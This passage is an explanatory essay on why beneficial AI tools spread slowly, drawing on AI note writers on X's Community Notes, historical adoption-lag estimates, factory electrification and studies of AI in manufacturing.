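# Why beneficial uses of AI spread slowly, and how to shorten the delay for safety-relevant tools

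## What does it mean for a technology to diffuse, and which AI tools are at issue?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology among the people and organizations that could use it. It tends to be slow. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, describes a path of years or decades from introduction to widespread use. It stresses that a technology does not spread quickly just because it is better than the old one, since users also have to hear about it, learn new skills, build infrastructure and adjust their institutions.

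Artificial intelligence adds a complication because it changes a great deal while people are still deciding whether to use it. Slow adoption is especially worrying for AI tools that help people find out what is true, make decisions, reach agreements or guard against a specific danger. These tools do no good until somebody with a decision to make uses them.

### From invention to diffusion

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats AI as normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. It separates four stages that people often lump together as "AI progress." *Invention* is the development of new methods. *Product development*, which the essay calls innovation, turns those methods into something people can use. *Adoption* is a person's or organization's decision to use it, and *diffusion* is the wider process by which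 adoption rises.

AI note writers on the social network X are a convenient example, because X publishes most of the data. X's Community Notes program began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and the public sees a note only if raters who normally disagree find it helpful. Until 2025, the system relied on human writers.

The invention is the large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. Product development came later, when X built an interface through which outside programs can fetch posts and propose notes. X's own team also built a program, the Community Writer, that works through the same interface. Adoption began when individual developers started using the interface. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly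 Scaling Community Notes*, count 65 accounts that began the entry test. Thirty-two went on to publish a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026. Of the other 33, 13 never submitted the 50 trial notes, 5 failed a quality check, and 15 passed the test but published nothing.

AI note-writing has spread on X's Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the public data by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that AI accounts wrote 0.2% of all notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. Human ratings still determine which notes the public sees, and Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of those notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

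An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and a given group using it, so its length depends on which events are chosen as the start and end. X opened the program to automated writers in July 2025 and admitted the first on 2 September, and AI went from writing none of the visible notes to writing half of them in under a year. If we instead count from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, reaching that share took more than three years. GPT-4 may not have been able to write notes that raters would accept, in which case the later start is the fair one. Disputes about whether AI is spreading fast or slowly can result from different choices of start and end points.

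### Breadth and depth of use

Many people may use a technology rarely, or a few may use it constantly. *Breadth of use* is the share of possible users who use the technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin. *Depth of use*, which they call the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses it and how important the tasks are.

These two measures differ greatly on Community Notes. R Street found 27 AI accounts among 1.4 million enrollment records, roughly one in 52,000, yet those accounts produced 13.9% of the notes that reached the public over seven months. The number of independent adopters is smaller still. In May, Indicator described the people behind the AI writers as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, DiResta (2026) had found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six accounts that dominate AI note writing. That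 fits the figures from Miller and colleagues, whose Community Writer alone produced 52% of visible notes in June. Much of the apparently rapid diffusion is therefore one company using its own product heavily on its own platform.

One in 52,000 is also a debatable measure of breadth, since most volunteers presumably don't want to run a bot. Breadth looks much greater if we count social media companies as the possible users and crowd-written notes in general as the technology, because Meta, TikTok and YouTube have all built something similar to X's system. But the companies differ greatly in depth. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, took posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked and looked for a corrective note on each. On X, 20.5% of the posts had one, compared with 3.0% on Instagram, which Meta owns. Meta replied that it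 labels twice as many posts a day as its former fact-checking program did, and that its notes are newer than X's. Both claims may be true, but Meta's figure measures volume. Depth includes the importance of the task, and AFP's list is a rough guide to which falsehoods professionals think are worth correcting.

### General-purpose technologies and what they need around them

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, computers and the internet are later ones, and language models look like another. A note-writing tool is one application of language models. The difference affects how quickly AI spreads, because one invention can serve thousands of applications, but each application needs its own product and adopters. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, as the Knight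 First Amendment Institute essay points out, so organizations may have to learn to use AI sector by sector, or even one at a time.

Applications also need *complementary investment*, which is money or effort put into training, data, processes and structure before the technology brings benefits. Fink and colleagues give the example of cars, which needed roads, gas stations and repair services as well as factories.

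Drafting text was only part of the Community Writer's work. Over four weeks in June 2026, its largest feed delivered 682,889 posts. The program drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and raters judged a note helpful on 946. To save volunteers' time, X's team built a model that predicts which posts are worth a note, several filters that reject weak drafts, and another model that withdraws notes when the early ratings look bad. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than that.

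DiResta, who studies election rumors, ran into related problems with far fewer resources. Access to posts on X costs money. Every note also needs a source, but state and local government websites frequently block automated visitors, and a better language model would not change that. So her program often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already said in public.

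### The S-shaped curve

Breadth of use tends to start slowly, rise steeply and then level off, with hybrid corn in the American Midwest as the classic case. The usual equation for this pattern is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

*Share* is the fraction of possible users who have adopted by time *t*, and exp is the exponential function. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, which may be well below 100%. *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* sets the curve's position in time. The share reaches half of *K* when *a* + *bt* = 0, or *t* = −*a*/*b*.

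To find how long the steep part lasts, let *p* be the share divided by *K*. Rearranging the equation gives a + bt = ln(p/(1 − p)). The right-hand side is ln(1/9), about −2.2, at 10% of the ceiling and ln 9, about 2.2, at 90%. So *bt* has to grow by 4.4, which takes 4.4/b years if *t* is in years. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes ten years if b = 0.44 and five if b = 0.88. At b = 0.44, the earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes about five and a half years, during which a technology that will later succeed may look like a failure.

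Efforts to speed up adoption can target any of the three parameters. If adoption starts two years sooner (a change in *a*), it reaches each later level two years sooner. Raising *b* makes adoption grow faster once it has started. Neither change helps people whom the technology would never have reached, because reaching them requires a higher *K*.

Economists have more than one explanation for the S-shaped adoption curve. In "epidemic" models, people adopt a technology after learning about it from earlier adopters, so adoption speeds up at first and slows once few non-adopters remain. In "rank" models, users differ, for instance in size or in their workers' skills, so the technology becomes worthwhile for some sooner than for others. Both can produce much the same curve, but the remedies differ. A public demonstration should help most where people lack information, and a subsidy should help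 most where the technology is not yet worthwhile.

The curve is of limited use for forecasting because its early part is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of *K*. It also describes only how widely a technology is adopted. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work across many countries in which the logistic curve was no longer a good approximation once researchers measured how intensively adopters used a technology. This makes sense for a technology like electricity, since a household either has it or does not, but there is no obvious ceiling on how many kilowatt-hours it will use.

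### Three groups of safety-relevant tools

Forethought is a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sorts the AI applications that might help people through that transition into three groups.

*Epistemic tools* help people find out what is true, make forecasts or make decisions. The AI note writer is one. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes another, a forecasting service that people could query like a search engine and that would return probabilities as good as an expert human forecaster's.

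*Coordination tools* help several parties deliberate, negotiate, or check that everyone is keeping an agreement. In automated negotiation, a neutral system would take each side's confidential position and search for a deal that every side prefers to no deal. An automated treaty inspector would examine sensitive material and report on compliance without leaking it.

*Risk-targeted tools* each address a particular danger. For example, screening systems stop people from synthesizing a virus that could cause a pandemic, and information-security tools make it harder to steal a powerful AI model.

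These categories overlap. For example, a forecasting system that both sides of a dispute trust could also help them negotiate. Safety-relevant tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents. The case for faster adoption therefore has to be made for each tool separately. It rests on *differential technological development*, the idea of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

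### What a delay costs when AI improves quickly

Before proposing ways to speed up particular tools, Forethought argues that bringing a key application forward by months may be enough. It does not expect anyone to do so by decades. When AI improves quickly, a short delay can mean a large difference in capability, and can determine whether a protective tool arrives before or after the threat it is meant to counter.

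If capability doubles every *d* months, a user who always works with whatever was best *L* months ago is behind by a factor of 2^(L/d). An 18-month lag therefore leaves the user 8-fold behind (2³) if capability doubles every 6 months, and about 23-fold behind (2^4.5) if it doubles every 4 months. To stay only 8-fold behind at the faster pace, the user would have to cut the lag to 12 months.

Those doubling times are illustrative, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured ones. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon," which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time.

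| Doubling time | Gap after a 6-month lag | Gap after an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (illustration) | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 4 months (illustration) | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 196 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 1.9-fold | 7-fold |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 4-fold | about 70-fold |

The spread in the last column is a reason not to rely on any one figure. The estimates also depend on the choice of test tasks. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, and at that pace the 18-month gap would be 10-fold instead of 18-fold.

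On another scale, the gap between models can't be expressed as a multiple. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best models' scores on it have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scores about 143, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released eighteen months later, scores about 162. Someone still using o1 in June 2026 was therefore about 20 points behind, but the ratio of the two scores has no meaning because the index has no natural zero.

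The formula also assumes that the user stays behind permanently. That fits an agency that has to approve each new version separately. But someone who subscribes 18 months late to a service that updates itself misses 18 months of use and then has the newest model immediately.

A real gap in capability need not mean an equal gap in usefulness. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear success criteria and little background to absorb. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists these as reasons why an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that the same speedup may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Judging a contested claim and brokering a settlement are such tasks, so the multiples in the table may overstate what late users of epistemic and coordination tools are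 missing.

Sometimes the obstacle lies outside the model. DiResta recounts that when a rumor spread on X that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, fact-checkers answered it quickly, and both people and AI programs submitted notes. None of the notes cleared the rating process, and a far more capable writer might well have done no better. In a direct contest, however, a small gap in capability can do great harm. If an attacker's AI finds a flaw that the defender's older model missed, it hardly matters how many other flaws the older model caught.

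## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

Historical estimates of adoption lags are usually in the decades. The best known come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. For most countries and technologies, there is no record of when adoption began, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date, and what "45 years" means depends on how they did it.

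### Inferring a start date from the shape of a curve

Historical statistics mostly give the amount of a technology in use, such as tons of shipping or kilowatt-hours of electricity, and they often begin long after the technology arrived. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains how to work backward from the way that amount grows. In simplified form, the equation is:

ln(use) = h + gt + c·ln(t − S) + income terms

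Here *t* is the year, *S* is the year in which adoption began, *h* sets the overall level of use and *g* is a steady growth rate. The income terms allow for differences in the size and wealth of economies. The start date is estimated from the term c·ln(t − S), which grows at a rate of c/(t − S) a year, quickly at first and then more slowly. The reasoning is that a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions, and each new version adds less the more a country already has.

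Suppose c = 1 and the statistics cover only 1950 to 1960. In a country that started in 1945, this term adds about 20% a year to use in 1950 but less than 7% in 1960. In a country that started in 1900, it adds 2% in 1950 and 1.7% in 1960. Researchers can therefore tell which country started later by how sharply growth slows, even though the data include neither country's first year.

Comin and Hobijn fitted the equation to American data to find *g* and *c*, assumed that both were the same everywhere, and then solved for *h* and *S* for every other country. The adoption lag is *S* minus the year of invention. For steam and motor merchant ships, which they date from an American steamboat patent of 1788, the estimated start is 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. Japan used more ships than Argentina relative to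 the model's prediction, but its curve was steeper, so its estimated start is later. Each start date is the one that best fits the country's whole curve, and may not be the year its first steamship entered service.

The lag also excludes the spread that follows a technology's arrival, so a country with a 45-year lag still has most of its diffusion ahead of it when the lag ends. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016) point out in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* that Comin and Hobijn assume the diffusion curve has the same shape in every country. Their lags therefore cannot show whether a technology spreads faster in one country than in another once it has arrived.

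### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues, at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles. The average lag is 41 years and the median is 36. Averages for individual technologies range from 2 years to well over a century.

| Technology | Start of the clock | What counts as use | Countries with a usable estimate | Average lag (years) |
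|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882, first commercial power station | Electricity produced | 73 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973, first microprocessor-based computer | Number of computers | 63 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983, TCP/IP protocol | People with access | 43 | 6 |
| 4G | 2009, commercial launch in Norway | People within reach of a network | 32 | 2 |
| Solar power | 1954, silicon cell at Bell Labs | Electricity produced | 35 | 56 |
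| Electric vehicles | 1973, General Motors prototype | Number of vehicles | 21 | 37 |

Lags depend more on the technology than on the country. When Fink and colleagues give each technology and each country its own average, these averages together explain 72% of the variation. Differences between technologies alone explain about 44%, and differences between countries alone explain 14%. Another 14% could be due to either, because the data cover different technologies in different countries. Comin and Hobijn's draft had a similar split, with 54% for technologies and 18% for countries.

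Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. But a new technology's lag is easier to predict from the technology itself than from the country adopting it.

### How far to trust the numbers

Part of the technology share comes from the choice of invention dates. Each technology has one invention date for all countries, so changing that date changes every country's lag by the same amount. The date can be hard to settle, even for a simple product in a well-documented economy. Sood and Van den Bulte mention three studies of microwave ovens in the United States that used introduction dates up to 11 years apart.

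In the table, solar power's lag starts with the first laboratory cell, while 4G's starts when customers could buy the service. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reproduces International Energy Agency figures showing that solar power took 29 years to get from the first cell to the market, and another 25 to reach 1% of the market in Germany, the first country to do so. If solar power's lag were measured from market launch, as 4G's is, its average would fall from 56 years to about 27. Solar would still be much slower than 4G, but the difference would be about half as large.

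The electric-vehicle figure also looks doubtful because electric cars are much older than the 1973 prototype chosen, and the data begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after it. The estimates hardly vary across the 21 countries, with a standard deviation of one year. For 2G, 3G and 4G as well, the average estimated start falls within about a year of the first year of data. This may be harmless, since agencies tend to start counting when a technology takes off, or the estimates may partly reflect when the statistics began.

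The 4G figure also counts people who live within reach of a 4G mast but own no phone as users, so the two-year lag mainly reflects how soon companies built networks. Fink and colleagues reject an estimate as implausible only if it puts adoption more than ten years before invention. Ten years is a small margin for steamships but five times the entire lag for 4G. About a tenth of the accepted 4G estimates put adoption before the 2009 launch.

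Only 1,275 of the 2,233 country-technology pairs (57%) passed the paper's tests of plausibility and precision. For personal computers, 63 of 64 estimates passed, but only 49 of 139 did for telephones and 23 of 110 for 2G. According to Comin and Hobijn, who kept 65% of their own estimates, an estimate can fail because the data are too noisy to show a curve or start after the curve has already flattened. Civil war or decolonization can also bend a country's curve the wrong way. Estimates for older technologies in poor countries are especially likely to fail, and Comin and Hobijn suspect that leaving them out makes those countries' average lags look shorter than they were.

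### Have lags become shorter?

Newer technologies have shorter lags in these data. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Fink and colleagues found that the lag fell by 1.1% for each later year of invention, or about two-thirds over a century.

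For technologies invented after 1990, the paper's estimate jumps to 5.7% a year. But that group contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive generations of one technology, and only 12 of its 90 observations come from advanced economies. The abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which doesn't match the paper's estimates of 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G.

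Recent lags would look short even if technologies spread no faster than before. The 4G data end in 2023, so they can't include a lag of more than 14 years. The researchers also chose technologies that had already spread widely, which leaves out any recent invention that will take half a century to spread. A fairer test would compare old and new technologies over the same part of their adoption curves.

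Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, measured how quickly 31 electrical household products spread in the United States. He timed each product's climb from 10% to 90% of its estimated ceiling, which avoids having to choose an invention date. The climb took about 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. On the logistic curve, the speed *b* doubled from about 0.32 to 0.64.

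So the acceleration is probably real, at least for American households. But Van den Bulte could explain almost all of it by growing purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the changing mix of products. If he is right, a new product spreads faster when people can afford it more easily or when it is a kind of product that spreads quickly, not just because it is new.

### Earlier arrival, unequal use

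A technology can reach two countries in the same year but be used much more in one of them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated both *S*, the date a technology arrives in a country, and *h*, the height of that country's curve. A later *S* moves the curve to the right, and a lower *h* moves the whole curve down. After adjusting for income, they treat the height as a measure of how deeply the country uses the technology.

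Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the gap between Western and non-Western countries narrowed in how soon technologies arrived but widened in how intensively they were used. For each year later that a technology was invented, the delay before it arrived fell by about 1.1% in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones (a group that includes Japan). Non-Western countries used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries on average, and this ratio fell by 0.5% for each later year of invention. The fitted line implies a ratio of about 55% for a technology invented in 1820 and 26% for one invented in 1970.

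*Technology Diffusion*, an earlier survey by Comin and Mestieri (2013), measures a country's lag in usage as the number of years since the United States last had the same level. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind, although it had long had electricity. Spain was 13 years behind in personal computers in 2002.

Sood and Van den Bulte found a similar split in breadth of use, using separate data on 15 household products in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. They measured time from the point when 1% of a country's households owned the product. The gap between rich and poor countries in the time to reach 10% of households stayed about the same, but the gap in the time to reach 50% widened. They suggest that the richest tenth of households may have become more alike across countries while the rest did not.

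Mobile networks may be an exception. In Fink and colleagues' estimates, developing countries' depth of use was 110% of the advanced-economy level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, compared with 46% for electricity and 50% for personal computers. They see this as a sign that digital technologies could narrow the gap. However, the underlying data again measure how many people are within reach of a network, and 135% is a model parameter, since a network can't cover more than the whole population. The evidence shows that companies built networks in poorer countries, but not how much people there use them. Even coverage remains very unequal for 5G, the newest generation. According to WIPO's report, 12% of Africans had access to it in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

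### What this predicts for software

None of the 31 technologies is a software application. The closest are personal computers and the internet, which both required people to buy equipment or build networks. By contrast, according to WIPO's report, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022 because the digital infrastructure already existed. The average lag of 41 years is therefore a poor forecast of how long a new AI tool will take to first reach a country. For anything available online, the lag may be close to zero.

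A forecast of almost no delay before the tool affects important decisions would be equally poor. The historical pattern most likely to carry over is that a technology arrives well before people use it deeply. Factories had electricity for decades before they gained much from it, because they had to reorganize around it first. A forecasting service could likewise have a few users in every government within a week and still play no part in any government's decisions ten years later.

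We can't tell from these estimates how long that later stage will take for an AI tool. They describe whole countries, and a country can count as having started when only a few of its organizations have. They also don't separate users who are free to try a product from those who need permission. For an agency that must approve a tool before its staff can use it, genetically modified crops may be a better comparison than 4G. According to WIPO's report, these crops took an average of about 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval, though crop developers also have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests, which software doesn't require.

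## Why do the gains wait until organizations change?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers had turned up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, in "The Dynamo and the Computer," the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electricity would have looked just as disappointing in 1900. The light bulb was two decades old by then, yet only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures, as quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rebuilt their factories around the motor.

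### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove everything. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history on which David drew, describes shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these "line shafts" to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The shafts and belts all turned from morning until night, however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. According to the History News Network, the engine also determined the shape of the building, since owners stacked several floors around it.

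Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower became available in 1885. By 1889 American factories had a little over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of 1% of their total capacity.

At first, factories replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. A textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, put two motors in its basement in the 1890s, next to the engines they replaced. One drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, through belts and shafts as before. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. This was a sensible way to start, because the owner had to change only the power source and could keep the rest of a system that everyone knew how to run. Even this change wasn't yet worthwhile for many large factories. The engineer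 Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but that big steam engines were still cheaper for plants that needed a lot.

In the next arrangement, called group drive, manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor. One group could now stop while the others ran, and the factory wasted less power turning idle shafts. Devine dates the change in thinking to the mid- to late 1890s. By the end of the First World War, few factories still used a single motor to turn the old line shafts, though some older plants did until the 1960s.

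Finally, manufacturers removed the shafts and put a motor on each machine, a stage known as unit drive. Unit drive requires more total horsepower because each motor must handle its own machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor needs only enough power for the machines running at once. A sign of this shift appears in Devine's statistics, where horsepower per unit of capital in American manufacturing hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36% in the next ten years.

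Wires could run anywhere in a factory, so machines no longer had to stand where a shaft could reach them. Manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work and spread a new factory out on a single floor. They could also shut down one part for repairs while the rest kept running. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites two older estimates that show why the layout mattered more than the power bill. Energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, while moving materials accounted for more than 20% of the average factory's wages.

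Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. In 1929, when electric motors supplied about 78% of the power for machinery, factories made 64% more than in 1919 with 5% fewer hours of labor and only 8% more capital. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power. This can't have been the whole cause, because growth-accounting studies, including David's, credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity, according to Damron.

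### Was the delay inside the factory or outside it?

In David's account, factories were slow to get electricity and then slow to reorganize around it. Later research with more detailed data suggests that the wait for electricity was the longer delay, at least after 1900.

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries in different American counties between 1890 and 1940. Energy-intensive industries near early hydroelectric plants had the most to gain from electricity. Their labor productivity rose quickly, "in contrast with established narratives," and investment and organizational change soon followed.

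Damron studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, including 714 cotton mills. In that time the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, and those that electrified became more productive than those that didn't. Water-powered mills were less likely to switch than steam-powered ones, probably because they had already paid for a power source that was cheap to run. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and sole owners, who found it harder to raise money. Being near a hydroelectric plant made a mill more likely to switch, but only within about 30 kilometers, because the grid didn't yet reach further.

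These findings are compatible with slow growth in the national figures. If factories that make 5% of a country's output suddenly become 20% more productive, total output rises by 1%, which is easy to miss. So the statistics of 1900 would have shown almost no gain even if every electrified factory had become more productive immediately.

Damron's data don't rule out a delay in learning how to use the motor, either, because they begin in 1905, when engineers had already spent a decade working out alternatives to the line shaft. A mill owner who electrified in 1915 could copy a layout that the owner at Taftville would have had to invent. If that is right, the need to reorganize might hold back a whole industry for decades but each later adopter for only a year or two.

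Evidence from several countries poses a harder challenge. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity bonus from it. The American productivity gains of the 1920s may therefore owe much to conditions in America, and they are a poor guide to how large the eventual gains from another technology will be.

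### Investment that looks like lost output

Reorganizing takes work, and the statistics mostly don't count that work as producing anything. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model of what follows from this. In slightly simplified notation, its central equation is:

Y + φI = A × F(K, U, L)

*Y* is measured output. *I* is investment in things that rarely appear in the accounts, such as new processes, training and managers' experience, and φ is the price of that investment relative to ordinary output. On the right, *K* is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labor, and *U* is the stock of intangible capital accumulated from past *I*. *F* is the function that turns these inputs into output, and *A* is total factor productivity, or how much output a given set of inputs yields.

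Official statistics cover *Y*, *K* and *L* but miss much of *I* and *U*. While a firm is reorganizing, its staff spend time on *I*, which the statistics leave out, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, *U* helps to produce ordinary goods. The statistics don't count *U* as an input, so they include its contribution in *A*, and measured productivity growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error first dips and then rises, like a J.

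Take a firm that produces 100 and then diverts 5 of that to redesigning its work. Its labor and machines stay the same throughout.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Unmeasured investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Measured growth | | −5% | 13.7% |
| True growth | | 0% | 8% |

The measured gain of 13.7% (108 divided by 95) is too high because the first year's measured output leaves out the redesign the firm was building. The true rise is 8%, but not all of it is productivity in the model's sense, because the redesign is now an extra input. If the redesign, which cost 5, yields 20% a year, it accounts for 1 of the 8 additional units, and productivity has risen by 7%.

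To apply the model to the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate investments that nobody records. If a firm buys $1 million of software and its market value rises by $3 million, they treat the other $2 million as the value of the training and new processes that came with the software. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level, after including the intangible investment that goes with computer hardware and software.

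That is a difference in level, built up over decades. The 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so over the next 13 years the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Software was still on the downward part of its J-curve, and the effect of AI was small but growing. The size of all these estimates depends on how one interprets share prices. Investors may value a software-heavy firm highly because it has reorganized well, because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic.

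### AI in American factories

In the example, the firm loses nothing during the redesign because the missing 5 has gone into an asset, and better accounting would remove the dip. But adopting a technology can also make an organization worse at its work for a while, which is a loss no accounting would remove. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses among manufacturers.

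They worked with the US Census Bureau to add detailed questions about AI to a survey for 2021, which covered about 28,500 plants. They also used an earlier survey on AI use in 2017 and compared the performance of about 55,000 manufacturing firms that year with their performance in 2012, when, they assume, almost none used AI. The technologies included machine vision for quality control and software for scheduling or sales forecasts. Generative AI tools came later. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021, though usually not much.

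McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use and estimated how productivity changes when a plant or firm scores one standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with more and less AI in 2021, allowing for size, industry, capital, management and other differences | −1.3% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | −1.9% |
| Plants that used AI more only because they didn't lack the expertise | −44% |

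The last estimate is meant to isolate AI's causal effect on productivity. If well-run plants are keener to use AI, a simple comparison would hide some of the harm. So the researchers used whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, which should affect a plant's use of AI but not otherwise affect its productivity. The resulting figure applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on this factor, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to have less of their information in digital form than others, so they may have had poor data for training AI.

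I would be a bold reader who took 44% at face value.

The estimate's margin of error runs from about 13% to 65%, and an earlier version of the work put the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. A manager who wrongly believes the plant has all the expertise it needs may also run it badly in other ways, which would exaggerate the harm. McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem. In small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, where the manager's answer didn't predict AI use, it didn't predict productivity either, as one would hope. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and for a typical adopter the estimates of 1% to 2% are the safer guide.

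Older plants lost the most productivity. For plants less than 25 years old, McElheran and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect on productivity from zero. Older plants that adopted AI also gave up management routines that had worked well for them, such as having frontline workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The researchers combined their own estimate with one from a field experiment on management in Indian factories, and calculated that giving up these routines explains roughly half of the older plants' losses. That share is approximate, since the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put it at one-third.

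The abandoned routines are good evidence that the dip is more than an accounting error. Plants also accumulated about $2.9 million more in half-finished goods, which suggests that production was not flowing smoothly. Lower profits alone would not be good evidence, because paying people to redesign work reduces this year's profits even if the redesign is an excellent investment. The plants also bought more robots and cut jobs. All of these estimates depend on the managers' answers about expertise, so their sizes are as uncertain as the 44%.

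Evidence for the upward part of the J is thinner. Firms one standard deviation higher in AI use in 2017 had 0.8% more growth in employment over the next four years, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in labor productivity. The initial productivity loss was 1.9%, so a 0.3% gain means that firms had not recovered most of it by 2021, although the two measures of productivity aren't identical. The comparison also leaves out firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues think their growth estimates are probably too favorable.

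### Management and the return to IT

The loss of management routines is worrying because earlier computers raised productivity most in firms that had them. The economist Raffaella Sadun describes her research on this with Nick Bloom and John Van Reenen in *How to put AI to work in your organization* (IESE Insight, 2026). They found that US multinationals got twice the productivity return from information technology that domestic firms did in the same industries and countries, and traced the difference to structured ways of hiring, promoting, rewarding and managing people. An old plant that drops such practices when it installs AI may be removing what it needs to benefit from it.

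Two of Sadun's recent cases show how a tool can fail to change the work around it. A multinational gave its whole sales force an AI assistant, and use reached more than 20% before falling to about 5% within weeks. The sales engineers had quotas to meet, and experimenting with a tool that didn't yet work well for them took time away from selling. The company then started over with a small group of willing users. In the other case, a bank automated routine tasks in its branches and promised no layoffs, hoping staff would use the spare time for harder work, such as loans. Productivity went up, but the staff kept to the easy tasks they already knew.

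### Teaching startups where to look

If part of the problem is that people don't know what to reorganize, showing them examples should help. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this in a randomized experiment with 515 startups. A firm has to discover where in its production process AI creates value, which the paper calls the "mapping problem".

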